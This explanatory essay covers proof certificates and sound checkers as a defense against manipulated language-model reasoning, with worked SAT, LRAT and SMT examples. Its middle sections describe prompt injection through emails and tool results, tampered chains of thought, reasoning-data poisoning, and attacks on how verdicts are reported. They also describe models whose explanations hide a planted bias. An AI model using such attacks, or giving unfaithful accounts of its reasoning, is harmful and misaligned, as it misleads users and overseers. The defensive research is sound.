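# Proof certificates and checkable outputs as a defense against manipulated reasoning

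## What a certificate is and what it promises

A certificate is data delivered with an answer that lets a separate program confirm the answer without trusting whoever produced it. For example, the equation 212 − 159 = 53 is a certificate for the claim that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. The program first checks that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53), then checks the subtraction. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

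*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the general rule. If g divides both a and b, and g = xa + yb for some integers x and y, then g is the greatest common divisor of a and b. In the example, x is 1 and y is −1. Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding g, outputs only g. A slightly extended version also outputs x and y, which are the certificate.

The check is the same whether the 53 came from a careful mathematician, a broken calculator or a cheat. A cheat also can't get a different answer accepted. The only common divisors of 212 and 159 are 1 and 53, so any other number fails one of the divisions. For 1, the cheat would need whole numbers x and y with 212x + 159y = 1, and there are none, because the left-hand side is always a multiple of 53.

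Certificates are interesting as a defense for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because checking a certificate doesn't depend on where it came from. Someone can lead a model to a wrong conclusion by planting text in its input, tampering with its reasoning or poisoning its training data. Catching every such manipulation is hard, but it isn't necessary if we accept an answer only when it comes with a valid certificate.

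A checker is the program that accepts or rejects a certificate. A checker C is sound if C(claim, certificate) = accept only when the claim is true. This must hold for every possible certificate, including one that an attacker spent a year on. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to guarantee that the claim is true. In the divisor example, it is schoolbook arithmetic and the short argument about differences. In a computer system, it includes the checker's code, the compiler, the machine the checker runs on, and the logic behind the rules. The purpose of a certificate is to keep the program that found the answer outside the trusted base.

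### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose twelve people want to form as many pairs as possible, but only some pairs are acceptable and each person can be in at most one. Finding the best pairing in a large group takes a fairly intricate algorithm, but checking that a pairing is the best can take a few lines of counting. In an example from McConnell and colleagues, the proposed answer has five pairs and leaves two people over. The certificate consists of four marked people and a separate group of three. Every acceptable pair either includes one of the four or joins two members of the group of three. The four can account for at most four pairs and the group of three for at most one, so no pairing can have more than five pairs.

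A user has to understand why those marks prove the answer, but not how the program found them or why suitable marks always exist, which is a much harder theorem. In LEDA, a software library of such algorithms, McConnell and colleagues count 280 lines of code for the program that solves the pairing problem and 26 for its checker.

Short programs can still be wrong. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) point out that an earlier published version of this checker never tested whether the submitted pairs overlapped, so it could have accepted an invalid answer that used the same person twice. They responded with a machine-checked proof that a rewritten checker works correctly. Such a proof is feasible for a small checker but often hopeless for the program that produces the answer.

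The size of the advantage depends on the kind of claim. A formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and searching them can be very slow, but one pass over the formula is enough to confirm that a given assignment makes it true. Showing that no assignment works requires a derivation, which can be long. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that certificates of this second kind grow exponentially in the worst case (unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt) and that the largest ones from recent solver competitions approach a terabyte. Easy checking is therefore common in practice but not guaranteed.

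### Where the idea comes from

Partial checks are old; al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra already had one for multiplication. The modern design principle came from a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1991 LEDA acquired a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent the library's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The drawing was a certificate that the graph was planar, so it proved the program wrong. The algorithm was correct, but the code contained a mistake that took Mehlhorn and Näher some days to find. They concluded that a program should output a justification for its answers that its user can easily check. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred of these "certifying algorithms".

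The work described so far addressed honest mistakes, but proof-carrying code also guards against malicious programs. Necula and Lee introduced it in 1996, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, for operating systems that have to run programs from untrusted suppliers. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described the scheme in more detail. The host publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may touch. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The host checks the proof with a small validator and, if it is valid, runs the program at full speed with no further monitoring. Necula contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which shows only who wrote the code and so doesn't protect the host from a trusted author's errors or occasional malice.

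Certificates became routine in solvers. A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve arithmetic, text strings and other kinds of data. If some assignment works, the solver outputs it and anybody can test it. Goldberg and Novikov complained in *Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas* (2003) that when a solver answered "unsatisfiable", the user could only rely on its reputation. They made their solver write out its deductions for a separate program to test. In the same year, Zhang and Malik built a checker for a rival solver, zChaff, which they described in *Validating SAT Solvers Using an Independent Resolution-Based Checker*.

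*Certifying SAT Proofs* (Heule, Hunt and Kaufmann, 2017) lists documented bugs in several kinds of solver and mentions that winners of a hardware verification competition in 2011 and 2012 had returned contradictory results. The SAT Competition began to require proofs in dedicated tracks in 2013, according to its *Certified UNSAT* (2014). Its current rules, *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, require them in the main track and disqualify a solver for a single wrong certificate. SMT solvers took longer because they have more kinds of reasoning to record, but *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) showed full certificates from the solver cvc5 on real-world problems. The paper puts a typical checker at a few thousand lines of code, compared with a few hundred thousand for the tools that search for proofs.

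What the guarantee covers has changed along the way. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues (2025) stress in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* that it applies to the particular answer and leaves open whether the algorithm is correct in general. In one respect, this is stronger than proving the solver correct. A bad certificate fails the check whatever caused the error, including a faulty chip or a cosmic ray during the run, which a proof about the solver's code doesn't protect against.

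Mathematicians have a similar tradition of writing formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean. A proof assistant contains many tools for constructing proofs and one small core program, the kernel, that checks the result. The formal proof is the certificate, and the kernel is its checker.

### A certificate compared with a chain of thought

Language models also produce something that looks like a derivation, called a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Models often do better on hard problems when they write one. But the same process generates both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning supports the answer. Huang and Deng (2026) review experiments on this in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. When researchers biased a prompt toward a wrong answer, models wrote plausible justifications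 that never mentioned the bias, and accuracy fell by about a third. In other experiments, researchers cut short or corrupted the chain of thought, and models often gave the same answer, so the answer could hardly have depended on that text.

A system that accepts a certified answer depends on the certificate, because the checker rejects the proof if a step it needs is spoiled. A reader can also judge whether a chain of thought holds up, and sometimes that works well, but the reader is then acting as the checker and, unlike a sound checker, may accept an invalid argument. Solver developers have faced a similar problem. According to Bjørner and colleagues, some tools for scheduling-type problems write out reasons for their conclusions in a form too rich for a simple program to check efficiently. Users have to trust those reasons, which the seminar's organizers judged unsatisfactory.

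### From question to action

A certificate covers one part of a longer process. Huang and Deng model most of that process formally, and an example from Barbosa and colleagues illustrates it. Companies that store files with Amazon Web Services write policies stating who may read the files. Suppose an administrator asks a language model connected to an SMT solver about such a policy.

1. The question arrives in ordinary language: does our storage policy ever let someone outside the company network read the private files?
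2. Somebody or something turns it into a formal statement. This translation into logic is formalization, and here the model does it. The resulting formula describes a request that the storage policy allows and the company's rules forbid.
3. The solver searches for such a request, finds that none can exist, and outputs the verdict "unsatisfiable" with a derivation as its certificate. (In other designs the model writes the derivation itself.)
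4. The checker reads the formula, the verdict and the certificate, and accepts or rejects.
5. The model turns the accepted verdict into a reported answer, a step known as narration: "No, outsiders cannot read the private files."
6. The administrator, or an automated agent, acts on the answer and puts the policy into service.

An adversary can try to interfere at any of the six steps. The certificate protects the link between the formula in step 2 and the verdict from step 4.

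### What soundness gives against an adversary

Within that scope, the protection is about as strong as any in computing. If the trusted base works, the checker rejects every false formal claim, whether it came from planted text, a poisoned model, an ordinary bug or anything else. The checker needs no information about the manipulation, the adversary or how language models work. Necula observed in 1997 that most tampering with a program or its proof makes validation fail, and that when validation still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. Proof assistants now take the same approach to AI-generated proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest checking procedure for any proof that may be malicious.

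Soundness restricts what a checker accepts, but it does not guarantee that the checker will ever receive an acceptable certificate. A program that rejects every input is sound but useless. An adversary can therefore still block certification by corrupting the certificate in transit, leading the model into derivations that fail, or steering it toward formulas on which the solver runs out of time. These attacks reduce coverage, the share of answers that come with an accepted certificate. If the system then refuses to answer, it loses only availability. If it falls back on the model's unchecked answer, the adversary can get a false claim through just by breaking the certificate. A rejection does not show that the answer was wrong, since the fault may lie in the certificate alone.

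A checker can accept true claims that a model reached through manipulated reasoning. Goldberg and Novikov noticed a similar effect with bugs, where their checker could validate a correct proof even though the solver had made one of its deductions by mistake. McConnell and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the user gets a correct result and has no reason to care about the tampering. That seems right for a single question, but less so when an adversary can influence which questions the model takes up, because a series of true answers can still be badly one-sided. An accepted certificate is also no evidence that the model that produced it is working properly.

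The guarantee also covers only the formal claim. A program that sorts a list should return the same items in order, but a checker that tests only the order will accept a sorted list of the wrong items. The checker also has to see the original input, since a certificate for an altered input can be valid. The gap between the formal claim and the intended one is wider for questions in ordinary language. Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, as the Lean Language Reference puts it, but not that the statement is the one anybody intended. In the storage example, the formula might name the wrong network and its certificate would still be valid. The narration step, where a model reports the verdict, is also vulnerable. Huang and Deng tested five open models at this step and found that planted text could make a model report the opposite of a checked verdict, even though the formula,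 the solver and the certificate were untouched.

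## How a model's reasoning is manipulated

To steer a language model's reasoning toward a wrong answer, an adversary can change the question, the documents and tool results the model reads while it works, the reasoning text itself, or the training data. Huang and Deng found that planted text can also corrupt how a checked result is later reported, but the attacks in this section affect the reasoning before any checker runs.

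### Four places to interfere

Small changes to a question's wording can flip a model's answer, or make its explanation wrong while the answer stays the same. A question can also contain a false premise, and the model may reason validly from it. An adversary only needs to supply part of the question, such as a contract clause that the user pastes in.

Documents and tool results are easier for an attacker to reach. Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads in order to change what the model does. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every AI agent that summarizes it. A compromised agent may then forward private messages or delete data. A model can also repeat a planted falsehood as fact in its answer.

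*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) lists several ways for outside text to enter a model's reasoning, including tool results that arrive partway through and working passed on by another model. The model then continues from a step it didn't write. Errors planted in a written proof work the same way. Asking the model afterwards may not reveal the insertion. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserted reasoning changed models' outputs, and the models' explanations left it out in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

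Attackers can also manipulate a model's reasoning through its training data, which is slower and hard to notice. Many developers train models on public collections of worked solutions. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the reasoning in some of these solutions and kept the questions and correct final answers. Models trained on them then produced the outputs the researchers wanted on topics that the training data didn't cover, with success rates above 70%. For example, altered chemistry solutions could bias a model's recommendations about online privacy. Scores on three standard reasoning benchmarks rose by 10–15%, so those tests would not have alerted a developer to the manipulation. Filters that look for unusual text failed to find the altered solutions. Language models used as reviewers did better, but only at settings that also removed a substantial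 share of the clean data.

### When models recover

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well nine open-weight models cope with tampered reasoning (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). They used 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue eight times, for a total of 168,000 continuations per model.

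The two harmless changes were a rewording of the reasoning so far and a correct step written by another model. The two noise changes were random characters and an unrelated encyclopedia passage. The three hostile changes were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the start of reasoning about a different topic.

A model passed on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. The models had nearly perfect pass rates in most cases, and results were similar on science and logic problems. Early changes reduced performance more than late ones. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the worst at recovering, while the two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

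Recovery seems to depend on doubt. Right after most changes, the models wrote more sentences questioning what had come before. Rewording, which kept the content but removed the hedges, lowered the share of doubtful sentences from a normal 15% to about 8%, as the models continued in the more confident style. It also caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. This is a problem for any defense that looks for errors, because the reworded text didn't contain any.

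Recovery also makes the reasoning longer. The unrelated passage increased its length by an average of 230% across the nine models. Two models account for much of that average, but the median increase was still 158%. A wrong step added far less, with a median increase of 16%. An adversary who can't change the answer may therefore still be able to increase the cost of producing it.

### When they adopt the error

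In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result. They changed digits in the calculated results of correct worked solutions, then showed the altered solutions to models as the models' own earlier thinking. On six word problems with a single changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the false figure every time, OpenAI's o1 did so some of the time, and o3-mini resisted. An explicit warning that the working contained errors helped DeepSeek-R1 a little but didn't help Kimi or Doubao, and o3-mini did worse with it.

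This disagreement more likely comes from the experimental designs than from the choice of models. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most easily misled models in the 2025 experiments, yet several smaller models trained on its output recovered well in 2026. Von Recum and colleagues removed everything after the changed step, so the model still had to solve the rest of the problem, and a wrong step tends to cause a contradiction in later work. Cui and colleagues supplied a finished solution whose steps were right but whose result was wrong. A model could simply copy that result, with no remaining work to expose the error.

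The arithmetic was also hard. One task was to multiply an eight-digit number by a seven-digit one, and recomputing a product that long gives little reason to trust the new figure over the one already there. Models detected the tampering more often when more digits were wrong, which fits this explanation. The test set was tiny, so the exact rates don't mean much.

Jia and Mu provide better evidence that difficulty matters. They altered one step in problems that a model had already solved and let it continue. Changing a number led Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Training for reasoning helped. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers in at most 17% of cases on any of three benchmarks, compared with 41% for Gemma and 66% for a Llama model of similar size. All three models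 have at most 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to large models.

The near-perfect recovery in the 2026 experiments probably happens only on problems well within a model's ability, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that even their 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve. Those problems must have been easy for the larger models.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

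On the grade-school problems, Gemma usually reached the right answer without remarking on the altered number, so the written reasoning can't have determined the answer in those cases. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this mismatch by making small changes to questions, tuned to spoil a model's explanation while preserving its answer. Across five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answer stayed right while the reasoning went wrong in 4–14% of cases on average. The highest rate from these changes was 19%, for a small DeepSeek model on common-sense questions. Changing the model's internal representation of the question, which an outside attacker normally can't do, produced the mismatch in up to 33% of cases.

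These figures should be discounted somewhat. The models had to state their answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning only justified an answer already given. In one comparison, random changes succeeded 10.0% of the time and tuned changes 14.7%, so much of the effect didn't depend on tuning. The answers weren't especially robust either, as tuned changes to the wording made the DeepSeek model's answer wrong in nearly half of the cases on average.

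A system that requires certificates rejects a right answer if its derivation is broken. This is mostly a nuisance, because the user loses a correct answer. A broken derivation is more serious for a person who reads the explanation to learn from it, or who trusts the next explanation because the last answer was right.

### Can a model police itself?

An external check would be unnecessary if models reliably caught their own errors, and they have become much better at this. Von Recum and colleagues gave several models flawed solutions from the BIG-Bench Mistake benchmark and asked them to find the first wrong step. GPT-4 is the only model in the table without special training for reasoning.

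| Correctly located first errors (%) | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Multistep arithmetic | Tracking shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

Even o3 failed on about one in eleven arithmetic solutions and more than a third of the sorting tasks, although nobody had designed those errors to escape notice.

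Models are also better at finding an error when asked to than at noticing one while they work. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines 15,200 pieces of reasoning from four older open models and finds that they mainly failed to notice errors. They were also poor at fixing them, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when they knew where the error was. The paper recommends leaving detection to an external monitor.

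A model's internal activations often contain information about whether its reasoning is correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell correct reasoning from wrong. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. The models reported an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5 in wrong reasoning and 4.87 in correct reasoning. Four attempts to use the internal signal to fix the errors all failed, including one that relied on self-correction.

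Newer open models still miss their own errors. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of four models review solutions by gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B to problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. In 1,920 solutions by one of the three, the panel flagged about 3% of the steps and rated 3,681 of them fatal. The most common self-monitoring failure was a long stretch of reasoning based on a false premise that the model never corrected, and it was almost always fatal.

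### More time to think

Letting a model reason for longer is an alternative defense that needs no checker. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested it on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. On arithmetic problems with hostile text in the input, and on questions about web pages with planted instructions, attack success mostly fell toward zero as reasoning time grew. The gains were clearest on tasks with an unambiguous right answer, while attackers kept finding loopholes in tasks with vague rules. Some attacks also worked by getting the model to think less.

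Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in open models. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. They also checked whether the planted material appeared in the reasoning itself. In one 14-billion-parameter model, it was absent about 90% of the time with 100 tokens but less than 20% with 16,000. If a model calls tools as it reasons, planted material in its reasoning can cause harm before the final answer.

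Results for 2026 models are mixed. Anthropic measured how often an automated attacker got two Claude models to follow planted instructions, with the models' thinking on and off. The attacker had practiced on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, far more favorable conditions than most real attackers have. The figures below exclude the effect of Anthropic's additional defenses against injection.

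| Successful attempts (%) | Opus 5, thinking | Opus 5, no thinking | Sonnet 5, thinking | Sonnet 5, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.68 | 3.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93 | 84.94 | 19.47 | 40.30 |
| Computer use | 0.18 | 3.57 | 2.25 | 4.86 |

Thinking helped both models at computer use, but it helped in only two of the four coding comparisons. The Opus 5 figures against the weaker coding attacker are also harder to interpret because a safety filter passed 57% of the requests to an older model.

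Training against attacks may matter more than thinking time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits such training with raising resistance to planted instructions from 96.23% to 99.79% on an internal test. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a slightly different version of the benchmark. All of these tests measure how often a model obeyed planted instructions, not how often a planted falsehood led it to a wrong conclusion, which is the failure that certificates address.

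### What an external check adds

An adversary can keep trying, so an attack can eventually succeed even when the model's average recovery rate is high. Against Opus 5 with thinking, the weaker coding attacker succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. A sound checker rejects every false claim, no matter how many times the adversary tries.

A high recovery rate also doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a model recovers 98% of the time, two out of a hundred fluent answers are wrong, and the model's stated confidence will hardly help to find them. A checker would reject those two, provided that the formal claims match the questions. This raises precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The model's own robustness complements the checker by improving coverage, since a model that recovers well will more often produce a derivation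 that passes.

The check helps most on hard problems with a formal answer, where Jia and Mu found models easiest to mislead. The altered multiplication results that fooled DeepSeek-R1 are an extreme case, because an ordinary computer can redo the calculation almost instantly. The check helps much less on easy problems, where models mostly recover without it. It can't help with a biased product recommendation or a forwarded email, because neither contains a formal claim to certify.

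## How SAT and SMT certificates work

SAT and SMT solvers have the most developed certificates of any reasoning tools. A SAT solver reads a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment makes each variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. The verdict is "satisfiable" if such an assignment exists and "unsatisfiable" if none does.

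### Two verdicts, two kinds of certificate

The certificate for "satisfiable" is a satisfying assignment. For example, setting x and y to true satisfies the formula with clauses (x or y), (x or not y) and (not x or y). SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lets a solver leave out some variables, as long as the values it lists don't contradict each other and make every clause true.

Adding a fourth clause, (not x or not y), makes the formula unsatisfiable, since each of the four possible assignments now violates one clause. Large formulas have too many assignments to try one by one, so the certificate has to be an argument that rules them all out together.

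Users often hope for the verdict "unsatisfiable". In the earlier storage example, "satisfiable" would come with a specific request that gives an outsider access to the private files, which the administrator could try. An adversary who wants a bad policy to pass has to fake an "unsatisfiable" verdict.

### A refutation, line by line

Here are the four clauses again, with numbers:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
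3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof first derives x, because if x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true and clause 2 would require y to be false. With x true, clause 3 requires y to be true and clause 4 requires y to be false, so no assignment satisfies every clause. The proof records this contradiction by deriving the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true.

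Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced a format for such proofs, LRAT, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2017). With x as variable 1, y as variable 2 and a minus sign for "not", the whole proof takes two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line begins with a number for the new clause, followed by the clause's literals and a zero. The remaining numbers, up to the final zero, are hints that list the clauses the checker should look at, in order.

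The first line gives the new clause x, numbered 5, and the hints 1 and 2. The checker first assumes that x is false, the opposite of what the line is meant to prove. Only y can still be true in clause 1, so the checker makes y true. Both literals in clause 2 are now false, which is a conflict, so the checker accepts clause 5 and adds it to the formula.

On the second line, the new clause is empty, so the checker has no literals to make false. Clause 5 contains only x, so the checker makes x true. Clause 3 then has only y left, so the checker makes y true. Both literals of clause 4 are now false, so the checker accepts the empty clause and with it the verdict "unsatisfiable".

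The checker never has to search or guess. For each hint, it counts the literals that aren't yet false. If one is left, it makes that literal true and moves to the next hint. If none is left, it has found a conflict and the line passes. If two or more are left, the hint is useless and the checker rejects the proof.

Suppose somebody deletes clause 4 from the formula and submits the same proof. The three remaining clauses are satisfiable, so a sound checker has to reject the proof. The first line still passes, because x follows from clauses 1 and 2. On the second line, the checker makes x and y true as before, but the last hint points to a clause that no longer exists, so the checker rejects the proof.

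An adversary could try three edits to hide the problem, and the checker would reject each. If the adversary drops the last hint, the checker runs out of hints without reaching a conflict. Pointing the hint to a different clause fails because all the other clauses are true when x and y are true. If the adversary adds the missing clause back as a new line of the proof, the checker tests that line by making x and y true and looking for a conflict, and it finds none.

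### Reverse unit propagation and deletion

The rule in this example is reverse unit propagation (RUP). Propagation means finding a clause with only one literal that isn't yet false and making that literal true. To justify a new clause C, the checker makes every literal in C false, propagates, and accepts C if it reaches a conflict. This is sound because every solution that makes C false must also contain each propagated value. A conflict means no such solution exists, so C is true in every solution.

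RUP suits modern solvers, which learn new clauses as they search. A certificate can be little more than a log of these clauses in the order the solver learned them, ending with the empty clause. The rule is weak on its own because propagation never splits a problem into cases. In the example, a proof can't begin with the empty clause because all four original clauses have two literals, so the checker has nothing to propagate until clause 5 is added. In a longer proof, the solver must supply enough intermediate clauses for propagation alone to justify each one.

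Solvers also discard clauses they no longer need, and a proof can record these deletions so that the checker can drop the same clauses and save memory. Deletions need no justification, because an assignment that satisfies a list of clauses also satisfies any part of the list. Unnecessary deletions can make a valid proof fail, but they can't make a satisfiable formula look unsatisfiable.

### Clauses that don't follow from the formula

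Some solver techniques add clauses that aren't consequences of the formula. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues give automated re-encoding and symmetry breaking as examples. In a simple case, the solver introduces a new variable z as an abbreviation for "x and y". One of the clauses that define z is (z or not x or not y). This clause doesn't follow from a formula that never mentioned z, because z could be false while x and y are true. Adding it is harmless because any solution of the old formula can be extended by choosing a suitable value for z.

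The RAT rule, short for resolution asymmetric tautology, allows such steps. The proof marks one literal of the new clause C as the pivot. The checker finds every existing clause D that contains the negation of the pivot, joins C with the rest of D, and tests the combined clause with RUP. If all the combined clauses pass, it adds C. In the abbreviation example, the pivot is z and no existing clause contains "not z", so the new clause passes without any RUP tests.

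The rule is sound because any solution of the old formula that makes C false can be turned into a solution of the new one by making the pivot true. This change makes C true and can only falsify clauses that contain the negated pivot. For each such clause D, the combined clause was true before the change, because RUP had shown that it follows from the formula. None of C's literals were true then, so one of D's other literals must have been. That literal is still true after the change, so D remains true.

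The clause missing from the tampered example also fails RAT. With "not x" as the pivot, the checker has to combine (not x or not y) with clause 2, (x or not y). This gives (not x or not y) again, which has already failed RUP. With "not y" as the pivot, the check fails the same way with clause 3.

A RAT step can shorten a proof. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues show two refutations of the same eight-clause formula. One uses only RUP steps and adds five clauses, while the other starts with a RAT step and adds three.

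Adding a RAT clause keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable but may exclude some of its solutions. An accepted proof therefore supports only the final verdict, and its intermediate clauses may not follow from the original formula. A language model that quoted one of these clauses as an established result could be wrong even though the proof was valid.

### DRAT and LRAT

The older DRAT format allows the same kinds of steps as LRAT but has no hints. It lists the clauses that the solver added and deleted, in order. The example proof in DRAT is just this:

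```
1 0
0
```

A solver can produce this with very little extra code, but the checker has to find the clauses to propagate by itself, and a single step may require thousands of them. LRAT's hints remove that search. For a RAT step, they also list every clause that contains the negated pivot. The checker still goes through the formula itself and rejects the step if a clause that needs testing has no hints, so an adversary can't get a bad step accepted by leaving a clause out of the list.

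Still older formats recorded each inference, which made checking simple. The 2020 SAT Competition no longer supported them because they were too complicated to produce, they took up too much space, and no recent participant had shown interest in them.

The usual compromise has been for the solver to write a DRAT proof and for a fast program, DRAT-trim, to work out the hints and produce an LRAT proof. A small trusted checker then reads the LRAT proof. DRAT-trim does not have to be trusted, because wrong hints only make the final check fail. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that it might even turn an incorrect proof into a valid one. This is harmless because the trusted checker checks the finished proof against the original formula.

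More recent solvers write the hints themselves. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe this as a major challenge in their solver CaDiCaL, which has to supply hints for all the advanced ways it simplifies formulas during the search. The related solver Kissat writes only DRUP, which is RUP with deletions. These proofs are easier to produce and more compact, but much slower to check. According to Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* (2024), RUP steps with hints have been enough, without RAT, for all the top solvers in recent competitions, apart from an exception in 2023.

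### Certificates for arithmetic

SMT formulas can contain statements such as x + y ≥ 3, where x and y are numbers. Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine explain in *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that axioms or a fixed structure, such as the integers, give symbols like + and ≥ their meaning. A certificate has to justify the steps that depend on this meaning, which is especially simple for linear inequalities.

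Suppose the constraints are x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 3. Adding the first two gives x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. In a uniform format, the third constraint becomes −x − y ≤ −3, and adding all three cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1, meaning that the checker adds each constraint once.

Other problems need other multipliers. If the third constraint is 2x + 3y ≥ 6, the multipliers 2, 3 and 1 give 2x + 3y ≤ 5 from the first two constraints and again lead to 0 ≤ −1. In general, let the constraints be aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ, where x is now the list of all the variables and aᵢ is the list of coefficients in constraint i. A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

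Σ λᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢbᵢ < 0.

The first condition makes the variables cancel, and the second leaves a false statement containing only numbers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever such a system has no solution in the real numbers. Finding the multipliers may take a long computation, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

These certificates fail in the same way as the SAT proof when somebody alters the problem. If the constraint x + y ≥ 3 becomes x + y ≥ 2, the old multipliers give 0 ≤ 0, which isn't a contradiction, so the checker rejects the certificate. The new constraints have a solution, x = y = 1.

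Some problems with no whole-number solution have no Farkas certificate. For example, 2x = 1 has the solution x = ½, so adding up the inequalities 2x ≤ 1 and 2x ≥ 1 can't produce a contradiction. A proof also needs rounding steps. The first inequality gives x ≤ ½, which rounds down to x ≤ 0 for whole numbers. The second gives x ≥ ½, which rounds up to x ≥ 1 and contradicts x ≤ 0. Larger problems may need many such steps, and some proof formats let a solver leave them out.

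### Combining logic and arithmetic

An SMT proof combines both kinds of reasoning. Suppose a formula requires x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, and also that either x + y ≥ 3 or x ≥ 2. A SAT solver that treated the four inequalities as unrelated true-or-false variables would find the formula satisfiable. The SMT proof adds clauses that say how the inequalities are related:

1. x ≤ 1 (from the problem)
2. y ≤ 1 (from the problem)
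3. x + y ≥ 3 or x ≥ 2 (from the problem)
4. not x ≤ 1, or not y ≤ 1, or not x + y ≥ 3 (arithmetic, with multipliers 1, 1, 1)
5. not x ≤ 1, or not x ≥ 2 (arithmetic, with multipliers 1, 1)
6. not x + y ≥ 3 (from 1, 2 and 4)
7. not x ≥ 2 (from 1 and 5)
8. the empty clause (from 3, 6 and 7)

Clauses 4 and 5 are true for all numbers, and the checker uses the multipliers to confirm them. The last three lines use resolution, a rule of pure logic that cancels a statement in one clause against its negation in another. The checker must implement both rules, but none of the solver's methods for deciding which inequalities to combine.

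Alethe is a proof format that grew out of the solver veriT. An Alethe proof consists of assumptions taken from the problem and steps that each name a rule, and it ends with the empty clause. The solver cvc5 has its own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), which follows cvc5's internal reasoning more closely than Alethe does.

Real proofs contain many more small steps, because SMT solvers simplify a formula before and while they solve it. The *Proof format* page of cvc5's documentation shows a proof for a short formula about three true-or-false variables. The proof has 22 steps after the assumption, and one of them only establishes that "d and d" equals d. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues report in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* that modern solvers have hundreds of such rewriting rules, which developers often change to improve speed. Any change can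 produce a step that existing checkers don't recognize. The developers of cvc5 therefore write many of these rules in a small dedicated language, and a tool can turn them into statements for the proof assistant Isabelle to prove.

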